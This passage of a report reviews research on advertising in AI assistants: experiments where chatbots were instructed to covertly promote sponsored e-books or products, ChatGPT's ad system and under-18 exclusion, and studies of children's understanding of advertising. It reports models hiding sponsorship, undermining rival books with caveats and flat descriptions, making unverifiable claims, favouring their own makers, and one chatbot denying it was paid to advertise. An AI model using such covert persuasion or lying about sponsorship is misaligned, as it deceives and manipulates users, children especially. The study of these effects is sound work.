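The direction of the bias also depends on the question. For Google's models, Dubash and Friedler found self-promotion, Finke and Casper found none, and *Value Leakage* (2026) found the reverse. It had models respond to a post that tagged a company by estimating how likely language models were to lead to human-level general AI by 2035. Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimate was about 3.9% lower when the post tagged Google, and Claude Opus 4.7's was about 3.2% higher when it tagged Anthropic. GPT-5.5's estimate didn't change when it tagged OpenAI.

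With ordinary products, fame helps a brand make a model's shortlist more than it helps it win the final pick. When Parikh had models draw up a shortlist and then pick from it, the brand that a model named first for a category made the shortlist 83% of the time but won only 31% of the picks. A random draw from the shortlists would have given it 30%. The winners were often smaller brands with a specialist following, such as DuckDuckGo over Google. The language of the question also affects which suppliers a model names. In *The Language of the Question Selects the Market* (2026), questions in English mostly brought up global suppliers, while the same model named a local supplier every time the question was in the local language.

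Sellers can also exploit these leanings without paying the assistant's company. *Incumbent Advantage* found that products with invented clinical evidence in their descriptions reliably beat the established brand, and that the evidence helped about as much as an extra 0.17 points in the product's rating. It is uncertain how much this affects ordinary shoppers, because most such studies use researchers' own questions and connect directly to the model instead of using the consumer app, as *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) points out.

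### Asking for a table

Maier and colleagues also tested four additions to the customer's message, each at most thirty tokens long, which the original study had not done. The most effective asked the model to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored suggestions fell from 46.9% to 1.0% for the open models and from 53% to zero for the two OpenAI models. By comparison, telling GPT-4o in the system prompt to act only for the customer lowered its rate from 45% to 26%.

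The paper's title credits the table, but the request also tells the model to choose by price. Adding the price rule without the table cut the open models' rate of favouring the sponsor to 2.4%, so the rule may account for most of the effect. Asking the model to be an independent travel adviser worked much less well, leaving the rate at 20.1%. The customer seems to need to say how to choose, which is easy when two similar flights have very different prices.

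A user who can't pay the rent and asks what to do is harder to help, because there is no list of options to put in a table and the person may be in no state to shop around. Maier and colleagues did not test their additions in this case. Without them, the open models promoted a payday lender in 958 of 1,000 trials and the OpenAI models in 200 of 200. The researchers counted promotions by searching for the lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", so a warning against payday loans would count as promotion. They put that error below 2% after reading 30 replies, which is too few to establish so low a figure, but only a far larger error would change the conclusion. They argue that only safety training can help such a user. Claude 4.5 Opus's near-zero promotion rate in the original study suggests that a model can learn not to promote these lenders.

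Young children may find it hard to ask for a neutral comparison. A customer who asks for one must already suspect that the first answer might not be neutral, and the models seldom reveal this. An adult who has dealt with salespeople may suspect it anyway. Besides suspecting bias, a nine-year-old would have to know which features of a construction set matter and put the request into words. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), a safety test that uses a language model to imitate children aged 7 to 11, instructs the model to write one to three simple sentences and to avoid phrases like "ignore your rules". These instructions reflect a judgement about how children talk rather than a record of real children, but the judgement seems sensible.

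Maier and colleagues recommend teaching the trick in schools, and an older child could probably learn it by heart. It would still suit the birthday question badly, because the child wants the present the friend will like best, not the cheapest acceptable one, and a kitchen speaker has to read the table aloud. A four-year-old talking to a doll can't use the trick at all. Someone else would have to build the comparison into the product for these children, and the company best placed to do that is paid by the sponsor.

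## An experiment in which chatbots sold books to adults

In January and February 2026, Salvi and colleagues tested whether people act on a chatbot's advice when it favours a sponsor. They asked 2,012 American adults to choose an e-book using either a chatbot or a search page, and secretly promoted some of the titles. In the group whose chatbot was instructed to push the promoted titles without admitting it, 61% of people chose one of those titles and 22% noticed any bias.

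### One book in five

The researchers ran two preregistered experiments, meaning they recorded their predictions and planned analysis before collecting data. They recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and accepted only people who read e-books at least one or two days in a typical week. The catalogue held 5,495 real Kindle titles from two lists of the decade's best books, priced from $2.99 to $10. Each participant picked one and expected to receive it afterwards.

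People in the search group typed a query and got pages of ten results. The others described what they wanted to an assistant that ran on one of five language models, made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The assistant searched the catalogue and displayed five books in a row that the participant could swipe through. In both versions, a program had picked a fifth of the books at random and marked them as sponsored.

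Because of that random draw, a sponsored book is on average no better a match for the reader than the other four. People unaffected by the promotion will therefore choose a sponsored book 20% of the time, which is the chance level. Anything above that is due to the promotion.

The first experiment had three conditions, with about 400 people in each. The search page listed its two sponsored books first. One version of the chatbot also put its sponsored book first, but showed every book with its ordinary catalogue description. The other version wrote its own descriptions, under instructions to make the sponsored book "significantly more attractive" and never to mention the sponsorship.

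The second experiment, two weeks later, used the same persuasive chatbot but varied how open the promotion was. One group of about 400 read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and saw a "Sponsored" label beside each of those products. For another group, the researchers told the chatbot to persuade subtly and avoid raising suspicion.

| | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection accuracy | Kept the book instead of $1 | Change in keeping it after debriefing |
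|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | −1.2 points |
| Chat, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | −3.2 points |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | −5.2 points |
| Persuasion with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.7% | −5.0 points |
| Subtle persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | −5.2 points |

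Listing books first on the search page had no detectable effect, since 22.4% is within the range expected by chance. Moving the same promotion into a chat had little more effect. The large increase came when the model was told to sell, and it was about the same size for all five models. Conversation alone therefore doesn't seem to make people easier to persuade.

The labels and warning lowered the rate by 5.7 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Allowing for sampling error, the true effect could be between a fall of 15 points and a rise of 4, so the experiment doesn't prove that labels are useless. Even a fall of 15 points would leave the rate for sponsored books at 46%, more than twice the rate expected by chance.

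Telling the model to be subtle reduced the sponsor's sales by about a third compared with open enthusiasm. A company that wants to hide its advertising would have to accept some loss of this kind, but its products would still sell at twice the rate expected by chance.

### Who noticed

After choosing, participants answered yes or no to whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Anyone who said yes then saw every book from their session and marked the ones the system had seemed to favour. Detection accuracy is the share of marked books that were sponsored. If someone marked three books and two were sponsored, they scored 67%. Anyone who answered no scored zero.

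Because of those zeros, a group's average is roughly a product of two figures:

detection accuracy ≈ share who noticed bias × accuracy among those who noticed

With the persuasive chatbot, 22.3% of people noticed bias, and those who did identified the right books with 80.1% accuracy, giving a combined score of 17.9%. The score is low mostly because few people suspected anything. Under the subtle instruction, 14.6% noticed bias, and their accuracy was still 68%.

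In the search group, 11.7% of participants reported bias, but only 24.4% of the books they marked were sponsored, hardly better than picking blindly. This suggests that perhaps one adult in ten will report bias without having spotted much. The experiments had no group without any promotion, so we can't calculate a proper rate of false alarms from them.

The question also asked about bias, which is not quite the same as advertising recognition. A participant might have heard the chatbot praise one novel and taken this for an opinion, since people ask a recommender for opinions. The difference is clearest in the labelled group, where the researchers had warned people and put "Sponsored" beside the books, yet 60% said they had noticed no bias. Some probably overlooked the labels. Others may have seen them and thought that openly promoting a book isn't bias. Salvi and colleagues suspect that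 people noticed the label without connecting it to the chatbot's arguments. The 35.1% therefore doesn't measure how many people knew they had seen an advertisement. That share may well have been higher.

The score is generous in one respect, because it doesn't penalise participants for sponsored books they failed to mark. Someone who was shown four and correctly marked only one got a perfect score.

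### A dollar or the book

To find out whether participants valued the book they had chosen, the researchers offered each of them a dollar in its place. They had offered two dollars in a pilot, and almost everyone took the money. At one dollar, between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, and the differences between groups were small enough to be due to chance.

Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models had created genuine conviction. The result is evidence against the idea that people clicked on the sponsored book merely to go along with the chatbot, because they would then have swapped it for cash more readily than the others did. But "conviction" seems too strong a word for a choice that more than 60% of every group gave up for a dollar, when the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. Perhaps participants didn't care much which book they got, which would have made them easier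 to steer.

Participants didn't find the sales talk unpleasant either. They rated their experience with the persuasive chatbot at 4.16 out of 5, the same as with the chatbot that only placed the sponsored book first, and higher than the search page's 3.85.

The researchers then revealed the purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored, and let everyone reconsider. In the persuasion group, about 152 of the 404 people had kept the book. Of these, 26, or roughly one in six, now took the dollar instead. Five people switched the other way, so the share keeping the book fell by 5.2 points. These figures include people whose book was not sponsored, who had less reason to feel cheated. In the search group, 10 of about 133 gave up the book.

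The labelled group had known from the start that the chatbot would promote certain books, yet it fell by 5.0 points, almost exactly as much as the groups from whom the researchers had hidden this. Its participants must have learned something from the explanation afterwards that the warning and labels had not covered, perhaps that the model had slanted its descriptions of all the books.

The researchers could not deliver the e-books and paid people the retail price instead. They discovered the problem only after collecting the data, so it can't have influenced anyone's choice.

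### How the models sold

Two of the researchers read samples of the conversations and identified eleven techniques, six for promoting a book and five for disparaging one. Three newer language models then checked every description, and a technique counted as present only if all three detected it. The models' results closely matched those of the human readers on a test sample.

The persuasive chatbot praised sponsored books extravagantly 96 percentage points more often than other books. It also more often tied them to the reader's stated tastes (by 65 points), made plausible claims about their reception that nobody could check against the catalogue (43 points) and cited their popularity (33 points). Plain falsehoods, such as an invented award, were rare, at 3 points. When a label disclosed the sponsorship, the models occasionally presented it as a sign of quality.

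The models also undersold the books that weren't sponsored. They were 55 percentage points more likely to add caveats or warnings to these books than to sponsored ones, and 42 points more likely to give them flat, perfunctory descriptions. The kitchen speaker's remark that 450 pieces "could take your friend a long time" would count as a caveat. The other three underselling techniques were unfavourable comparisons, unverifiable claims that readers had been disappointed, and false criticisms.

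To see which techniques went with sales, the researchers fitted this equation to about 1,200 conversations:

Yᵢ = α + Σₖ βₖΔₖᵢ + (terms for condition and model) + εᵢ

Yᵢ is 1 if participant i chose a sponsored book and 0 otherwise. Δₖᵢ measures how far the model's use of technique k favoured sponsored books in that conversation. For praise, it is the share of sponsored books that the model praised minus the share of other books that it praised. For techniques that criticise a book, the subtraction is reversed. βₖ is the change in the probability of choosing a sponsored book associated with an increase in Δₖᵢ from 0 to 1, α is a constant, and εᵢ is the part of Yᵢ that the equation does not explain.

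Caveats about the other books had the strongest association with sales (β = 20.9 percentage points), followed by flat descriptions of those books (18.9) and appeals to the reader's tastes (11.8). Praise showed no clear relationship with sales, but it may still have an effect, because the models praised the sponsored book in practically every conversation and there were almost none without praise for comparison. The other figures are correlations, since the models chose their techniques during the conversations. For example, a reader who says a lot about their tastes gives the model more to appeal to, and may also be readier to take its advice.

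Still, the pattern could help explain why so few people noticed. People watching for advertising listen for too much praise of one product, so a lukewarm sentence about a different book doesn't sound like an advertisement. When the researchers asked the models to be subtle, the gap between books in their use of flat descriptions fell from 42 points to 8, and in their use of personal appeals from 65 to 33. The gap for caveats, the technique most closely tied to sales, fell only from 55 to 38, one of the smallest drops.

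### Advertisements in answers to other questions

Salvi and colleagues' participants had come to shop, so they expected recommendations. In *Ads that Talk Back*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied 179 American adults who were not shopping. The researchers told them that the study was assessing a chatbot's personality, and gave them tasks such as planning meals, writing a story or drafting a cover letter.

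The researchers' software sorted each request into a topic, picked a matching product and built a profile of the user from the conversation. It then instructed the model to mention the product in its reply. A request for a travel itinerary for Seoul could lead to a mention of the booking site Expedia, and a request for a diet and exercise routine could lead to one of the calorie-counting app MyFitnessPal. Some participants got these advertisements without a label, some got them with a small "Sponsored" link under the reply, and some used a chatbot without advertisements. Each version ran on either GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5, which made six groups of 28 to 31 people.

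In the groups with advertisements, between 67% and 88% of the adults said that they had noticed products or brands in the replies, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant thought that LinkedIn Learning and the other products were "trustable brands" and saw nothing to worry about. Others mistook the advertising links for references, which made the chatbot seem more credible.

Tang and colleagues report that 51.7% of the participants who had the "Sponsored" link noticed it, and two clicked on it. Many more people talked to the chatbot about the advertisements, for instance by typing "Remove the portion about Nike, please." One participant asked the chatbot directly whether it was being paid to advertise, and complained that it had said no. This answer is worrying because asking is the most natural defence for someone who has become suspicious, and it needs no special knowledge.

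On average, participants whose GPT-4o chatbot advertised products rated it more helpful than the comparison group rated theirs. When the advertisements had no label, they also viewed the products 19.1% more positively than any other group did. GPT-3.5 was clumsier, and one participant called it "more of a salesperson". Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, write that many users preferred the replies with advertisements, but each participant used only one chatbot, so nobody compared the two. The preference is a difference in average ratings between groups of about 30 people, which a few easily pleased participants could produce. It is safer to conclude that the advertisements did not put people off much.

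Advertising made the chatbot's answers slightly worse. Tang and colleagues report in their slides a loss of 2% to 3% on reasoning, maths and coding tests, while Tang and Shin report 3% to 4% on many tasks. These were standard test questions, so the figures don't measure how good the participants' meal plans were. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, also gave the advertising version lower marks in every category of a conversation test. A loss this small would be hard for a user to notice, and people evidently still found the chatbot helpful.

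The advertisements were also unusually frequent, averaging nearly eight per conversation, because the software put one into every reply where the product was remotely relevant. A company that advertised less often would give its users fewer chances to notice the advertising.

### How far the figures reach

In Salvi and colleagues' main condition, the system prompt told the models to "strongly nudge" people and not to be afraid of being explicit, which is a stronger instruction than the request to "prioritize displaying" certain airlines in the flight experiments. It also said, truthfully, that the participants had consented to deception, which may have made the models more willing to comply than they would be in a shop. The 61.2% is best understood as a measure of what such models can do when instructed this way, not as an estimate of what any existing shopping assistant does.

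The purchase was also unusually easy to influence. A reader gives up little by choosing a different novel, and the participants weren't spending their own money. People might resist more when buying a laptop. On the other hand, a real advertiser could target customers who already lean towards its product, while the experiment assigned sponsorship at random. Participants also had to choose something, whereas in ordinary life people don't act on most recommendations, at least not quickly. *Straight to the Product* (Ai, 2026) linked people's conversations with AI assistants to their later visits to twenty large online retailers. Among shoppers who had not been to the store in the past week, visits to the named product within a day rose about a hundredfold, from 0.02 to 2.07 per 100 answers, but about 98 answers in 100 still led to no visit in that time.

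The participants in both studies were adults, and three-quarters of those in the book experiments used an AI assistant at least a few times a week. They read the recommendations on a screen, with the competing books side by side, and could take as long as they liked. If only 22% of such people notice when a chatbot is pushing a book hard, it seems unlikely that nine-year-olds listening to a kitchen speaker would do better. But neither study tested this, and the labels' weak effect on adults doesn't settle how a warning would affect a child. Researchers have tested warnings for children separately, with television and online video.

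Researchers could not simply repeat the book experiment with children and compare the scores, because many nine-year-olds would struggle with the word "bias". A child who noticed the chatbot pushing one book but didn't know the word would answer no and score zero. A fairer version would ask children whether the assistant wanted them to pick a particular book, and then why it might want that. The adults were not asked the second question, so some of the 22% who noticed bias may not have realised that someone was supposed to be paying for it.

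## Advertising in ChatGPT and other assistants in 2026

The chatbots in those experiments promoted products because researchers had instructed them to. OpenAI began showing real advertisements in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026. They appear below the answer and carry a label. OpenAI says that the ads don't change the answer, and that it doesn't show them to accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s. If the ads don't change the answer, they are ordinary labelled advertising with no hidden commercial intent. Outside researchers have confirmed the part that is easiest to check, that the ads are separate from the answer on the screen.

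### From a US test to 89 countries

Users were already suspicious before OpenAI sold any ads. In December 2025 a paying subscriber posted a screenshot of ChatGPT suggesting the app of Peloton, an exercise company, in an unrelated conversation. OpenAI staff replied that nobody had paid for the suggestion. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, then said that anything that feels like an ad needs care, conceded that OpenAI had fallen short, and announced that it had turned such suggestions off. Google had similarly issued a denial and then an apology over *Beauty and the Beast*. Both denials may have been accurate, but users could not tell an unpaid suggestion from a paid one.

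OpenAI first tested ads in ChatGPT on logged-in adults in the United States who used the free version or Go, a low-cost subscription (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). The more expensive plans have no ads. Pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand followed, and by 11 August the ads had reached the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. At the end of that month, they were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, dated 21 October, reports ads in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers. It also says that over 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, though many of them are on plans or in places without ads.

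OpenAI loosened its advertising rules as the business grew. In February it kept ads away from "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* that by August the company was accepting some health and finance advertisers and had changed its rules four times since March. Health advertisers must be approved, and OpenAI says it won't place any ad beside a conversation about someone's own health.

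How often people see ads depends heavily on what they talk about. Among American desktop users, ads appeared in 47% of chats about video games, according to *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats* (Southern, 2026). Many children talk about video games, but so do many adults, and the figure doesn't distinguish between them. *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, by SE Ranking, a company that sells marketing software, found that about one ad in seven was unrelated to the prompt. In the news and politics category, more than half were unrelated. Showing any ads in that category may conflict with OpenAI's promise about politics, although a question about the news needn't be political.

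### How ChatGPT picks an ad

When someone types the birthday question into the free version of ChatGPT, one system writes the answer and another looks for an ad. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), the ad system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. It searches an index for ads with similar embeddings, while a language model trained for the purpose reads the chat and suggests other candidates. If the ad system is slow or fails, the answer still appears.

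The system also uses the ad's wording, the page it links to and hints from the advertiser, according to OpenAI's help page for users, *Ads in ChatGPT*. If the user has left personalisation on, the system can draw on past chats and ChatGPT's saved memories. Turning personalisation off does not remove the ads, because the current conversation is enough to choose one. Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of clicks.

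When several ads would fit, the advertisers compete in what OpenAI's help page for advertisers calls a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". In the textbook version of such an auction, each ad gets a score and the highest score wins:

score = bid × relevance

price = runner-up's score ÷ winner's relevance

Say Tumblecraft bids $4 for a click and has a relevance of 0.9, which gives it a score of 3.6. A clothing shop bids $5, but its relevance is 0.5, so its score is only 2.5. Tumblecraft wins and pays 2.5 ÷ 0.9, or about $2.78, just enough to beat the shop. Weighting bids by relevance stops a rich advertiser from getting its ads into every conversation simply by bidding more. It also makes ads resemble the answers they appear under, so they are harder to recognise, even with a label.

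By default, the model that writes ChatGPT's answer has no access to the ad shown with it. This is a safeguard, since the model can't favour an advertiser it can't identify. To ask about an ad, a user has to share it with ChatGPT through a menu. If a child sees a picture of a castle in an ad under the answer and asks whether ChatGPT thinks it's good, ChatGPT can't tell which castle the child means unless the child finds that menu and shares the ad.

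Under its *Advertising Terms* (2026), OpenAI can set and change the format, placement, size and labelling of every ad. Advertisers therefore cannot insist on a fainter label, though OpenAI could introduce one.

### How the exclusion of under-18s works

OpenAI shows no ads on an account if its age information gives an age under 18. It also shows none if a model predicts that the user is under 18, even when the user has claimed to be older. The model considers the stated age, how long the account has existed, the usual times of use, patterns of use over time and the general topics discussed. OpenAI applies the prediction only "where available", so in some cases it may have only the stated age.

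The table applies these rules to a child on the free version in a country with ads.

| Situation | What the child sees |
|---|---|
| Gives a true age under 18 | No ads |
| Claims to be an adult, and the model predicts a minor | No ads |
| Claims to be an adult, and the model agrees | Ads, as for an adult |
| Uses a parent's account | Ads, unless the account as a whole looks like a minor's |
| Uses ChatGPT without logging in | Ads that OpenAI considers suitable for all audiences |

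Age prediction is hardest when a child uses a parent's account. Every signal may correctly indicate that the owner is an adult, and a child who borrows the account for ten minutes after school won't change a pattern built up over two years. The ads may also draw on the parent's earlier chats. More accurate prediction wouldn't solve this problem, because the model estimates the age of the account's owner rather than the age of the person typing.

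Logged-out use weakens the rule more than it first appears. In February OpenAI said the test was for logged-in adults, but the help page from October describes ads in "logged-out experiences", where there is no account to record the user's age. OpenAI sensibly restricts ads with mature content to eligible logged-in users. But "appropriate for all audiences" describes an ad's content, and a toy advertisement easily meets that standard even though a nine-year-old would find it hard to resist.

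A child whom the model classifies as an adult could see a wider range of advertising than one who never logs in. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), for instance, reports results for WeightWatchers, among other advertisers. It also mentions guardrails that keep ads out of emotionally vulnerable conversations. These should keep weight-loss ads away from a fifteen-year-old who writes unhappily about their body, but might not if the child only asks for low-calorie recipes.

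OpenAI's help page gives no error rate for age prediction. The useful figure is the share of children claiming to be adults whom the model misses, preferably broken down by age. Overall accuracy wouldn't be much use because if 50 of every 1,000 accounts belonged to such children, a model that classified everybody as an adult would be 95% accurate but miss all of them. Measuring the share missed would require children whose ages researchers know for certain to use their own accounts as usual for weeks. Test accounts run by adults pretending to be twelve would be a poor substitute, since the model relies on users' habits.

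OpenAI loses advertising revenue when its model mistakes an adult for a child, because that user sees no ads, but it earns revenue when the model mistakes a child for an adult. OpenAI has legal and reputational reasons to be careful, but this incentive is a good reason to want the figure published.

### An audit with 91 invented users

*The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, published in August 2026 by Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa, is the most thorough outside examination of ChatGPT's ads. They used a sock puppet audit, in which researchers create accounts for invented people and record what the system shows each of them. Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) then discussed the study in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, written for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank.

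Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes how researchers built 91 accounts to represent people of different incomes and racial or ethnic groups, based on neighbourhood characteristics. They collected 3,602 ads by 191 advertisers from 335 prompts and more than 127,000 conversations, or about one ad for every 35 conversations. This rate is far lower than in the commercial samples, presumably because most of the prompts were less commercial or because the system was newer. Retailers and information companies placed roughly 57% of the ads, which mostly promoted a company rather than a particular product.

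Accounts linked to lower median household incomes were more likely to see ads. Each additional $1,000 of median household income was associated with 2% lower odds of seeing an ad (odds ratio 0.98). Over a difference of $50,000, the odds would fall to about 0.36 times their original level (0.98⁵⁰). Because the published ratio is rounded, the true figure could be anywhere between 0.28 and 0.47. The researchers found no significant relationship with race, but they caution that their sample was too small to settle the matter.

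The cause of the difference in income is unknown. Advertisers may have aimed at certain areas, since ChatGPT's ad system can use a person's general location, or the invented users may have talked about different things. The audit does not show that OpenAI targets poorer people. In real life, the price of a Plus subscription also makes poorer people more likely to see ads, because anyone who can afford it can get rid of them, and so can their children.

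The audit varied income and race but not age, so it doesn't show whether the exclusion of minors works. It confirmed that ChatGPT kept its ads clearly separate from the text of its answers. In November, Pouryousef and colleagues wrote that they knew of no other audit of ads in a chatbot that the public uses.

### Whether the answers stay the same

Visually separating an ad from the answer above it doesn't show whether advertising affects the answer. A newspaper can print its advertisements in separate boxes and still criticise its advertisers less. No published outside study appears to have directly tested OpenAI's claim that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers.

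SE Ranking found that in 96.37% of ad placements, the answer did not cite the advertiser among its sources. This suggests that buying an ad does not also buy a citation, but an answer can recommend a company without citing its website. The data also lack a baseline for how often advertisers would be cited if they weren't advertising. A well-known travel site, for example, would sometimes be cited anyway.

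A proper test would compare how often ChatGPT recommended a company when the company was advertising and when it wasn't, with nothing else changed. OpenAI lets free users switch off ads in return for fewer messages, which allows a rough comparison, but doing so can also remove tools such as image generation. An advertiser could run a better test by turning its own campaign on and off at random. But OpenAI's advertising terms prohibit customers from generating "repetitive" or otherwise invalid queries in the ad service, so a researcher who bought ads for this experiment would probably need OpenAI's permission.

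Even a perfect experiment of this kind would miss favouritism introduced in training. If OpenAI trained its next model to be slightly more enthusiastic about shopping, everybody would get the more enthusiastic answers, with or without ads. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, makes the related point that users can't check for subtle favouritism without access to the training data or the fine-tuning. Neither point is evidence that OpenAI has trained a model this way.

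### Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, xAI and Anthropic

Google has gone further than OpenAI by showing ads to all users by default in AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results, as Qiu and Mei note. It draws these ads from the campaigns that companies already run on its search and shopping services. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) adds that ads appear in Google's AI Mode, Microsoft's Copilot and Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus. Rufus is a slightly different case, because adults at least know that a shop wants to sell them something.

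Conversations with an assistant can be used for advertising even if they contain no ads. In October 2025, Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with its assistant to personalise the ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. Elon Musk told advertisers in August 2025 that they would be able to pay to appear in suggestions from Grok, xAI's chatbot. Paid suggestions are much closer to hidden advertising than an ad in a box under the answer, and whether users could recognise them as advertising would depend on how they were labelled.

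According to Qiu and Mei, Anthropic has instead promised that Claude's users will see no sponsored links beside their conversations, that advertisers won't influence the answers, and that Claude won't include third-party product placements that users haven't asked for. The promise doesn't cover Anthropic's own products, which may matter given how readily its models recommended Claude in Parikh's tests. Its advertising slogan was "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* doubts that the promise will last, arguing that Anthropic could attract users with an ad-free product and change course once costs rise, much as OpenAI changed its mind.

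### Ads that arrive through tools

A company can keep this kind of promise and still pass on someone else's advertising when the outside tools its assistant uses return results that contain ads.

In their census of tool servers, Pouryousef and colleagues found signs of advertising on fewer than one in a hundred open servers. The people who ran the tools had inserted 54.4% of the 5,163 distinct ads themselves. Advertising networks and other outside services accounted for 4.0%, and the researchers couldn't trace the rest. Labelling is difficult to enforce under these conditions, since a rule adopted by a few large networks would reach very few of the servers. Ad blockers don't help much either, because a widely used blocklist recognised only 4.5% of the ad links, and 64.9% of the links hid where they led.

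Tool operators also have a reason not to label sponsored items. Pouryousef and colleagues cite experiments in which models were less likely to choose an item marked "Sponsored". An operator that discloses sponsorship may therefore lose sales to one that hides it, before a person has seen either product.

They propose attaching a standard label to each paid item as separate data, so that the app can display it whatever the model writes. This seems right for devices with a screen. A kitchen speaker without one would have to read the label aloud, and the child would have to understand it. The study measured what the servers sent, not what reached the user, and how often assistants keep the label in their answers is still unknown.

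### The argument over OpenAI's promises

Most critics accept that ChatGPT's current ads are visible but worry about where they will lead. Zoë Hitzig, an economist, resigned after two years at OpenAI on the day it began testing the ads, and warned that the company risked repeating Facebook's mistakes (Edwards, *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads*, 2026). CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest law clinic, argues that advertisers are a second group of customers with more money than users, so a company will gradually fit its users to its advertisers' needs. The University of Sydney's *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (2026) asks whether voluntary safeguards can hold once advertising becomes central to the business. A US senator has written to AI companies about the matter.

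OpenAI replies that ads pay for free access, that it puts users' trust ahead of revenue and doesn't try to maximise the time people spend on ChatGPT, and that there will always be a way to avoid ads. In March it reported that the ads had no effect on its measures of trust and that few people dismissed them. These findings suggest that the ads don't annoy people much, but they don't show whether the ads influence them. The adults in the book experiment liked the chatbot that was secretly selling to them just as much as the one that wasn't trying to persuade them, so trust would probably stay steady whether ads were harmless or well hidden.

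OpenAI's own plans are better evidence for the critics. In August, the company said it would explore ways for businesses to reach people "in more native ways in ChatGPT". In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which users can chat with after clicking on an ad. In October, OpenAI introduced ads made of several images. Its *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) illustrates these with grocery pictures that appear while ChatGPT is generating an image for the user.

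Sponsored Agents don't necessarily break any promise, because the user chooses to open the advertiser's agent and its replies are not ChatGPT's answers. An adult will probably still remember, several messages later, that they are talking to an advertiser's agent. A child who has got past the age check may not, because the label was on the ad and the conversation that follows looks much like the one before it.

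## At what age children recognise advertising and its purpose

Most of what researchers know about children's understanding of advertising comes from showing them television commercials. Carter, Patterson and colleagues (2011), in *Children's understanding of the selling versus persuasive intent of junk food advertising*, played a McDonald's commercial to 594 children aged 4 to 12 at ten primary schools in Perth, Western Australia. To test whether the children knew what television advertising is for, the researchers had them pick a picture to show their answer and discuss the question in groups of three or four.

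By age 7 or 8, most of the children understood selling intent on both tests, and by 11 or 12 the figure was 90%. Understanding of persuasive intent developed much later, and even in the oldest group only 40% had it. A child may know that McDonald's wants people to buy burgers without seeing that the commercial makes the burgers look fun so that children will like them.

The 40% may even be an overestimate. In Belgium, Hudders and Cauberghe (2018) showed 180 children part of a cartoon film that contained a commercial for the Wii games console. According to Packer and colleagues, 1% of the 7- to 9-year-olds and 12% of the 10- to 12-year-olds understood persuasive intent. In Perth, children who were unsure could pick up an answer from others in the discussion group, which might explain part of the difference.

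In *Comparing children's and adults' cognitive advertising competences in the Netherlands*, Rozendaal, Buijzen and Valkenburg (2010) surveyed 294 children aged 8 to 12 and 198 adults aged 18 to 30. Most children recognised advertisements as well as adults did by age 9 or 10, but at 12 they still understood both selling and persuasive intent less well than adults did.

The same three researchers also studied whether children understand particular tactics. According to CcaM's *Esther Rozendaal, Moniek Buijzen and Patti Valkenburg have received the Best Paper* (2012), they first asked 34 advertisers of children's products what effect they hoped to achieve with each of six tactics, then surveyed 209 children. One of the six was the appeal to popularity among other children, which the kitchen speaker used for the Tumblecraft Castle. *Children's understanding of advertisers' persuasive tactics*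 (2011) reports that children generally understood celebrity endorsement earlier than the other tactics, and product demonstration later. Understanding grew between the ages of 8 and 12, with a marked rise around 10, when children are slightly older than the nine-year-old in the kitchen.

### Why the ages differ

Wilcox, Kunkel and colleagues (2004), in *Report of the APA Task Force on Advertising and Children*, reviewed the research for the American Psychological Association and concluded that most children don't recognise persuasive intent before the age of 7 or 8. They describe an eight-year-old's understanding as rudimentary, because children of that age tend to know that commercials are trying to sell something but don't necessarily know that they are biased. Carter and colleagues would call this selling intent, and they found it at the same age. The report therefore doesn't show that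 American eight-year-olds are ahead of the many twelve-year-olds in Perth who didn't recognise persuasive intent.

Other researchers blur the distinction between selling intent and persuasive intent further. *Children's recognition of advertisements on television and on web pages* (Blades, Oates and Li, 2013) reports that all the 9- and 11-year-olds in a Chinese study could explain persuasive intent. However, the study tested whether children could explain that an advertisement is there to get people to buy the product, which is selling intent. A child who passed this test could therefore fail the one used in Perth.

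Martin's 1997 meta-analysis of 23 studies also combined the two, as Wilcox and colleagues complain. It found a correlation of 0.37 between age and understanding, so age accounted for only about 14% of the variation (0.37 squared). Some of the rest must reflect differences between children of the same age, but some presumably reflects differences in the questions researchers asked.

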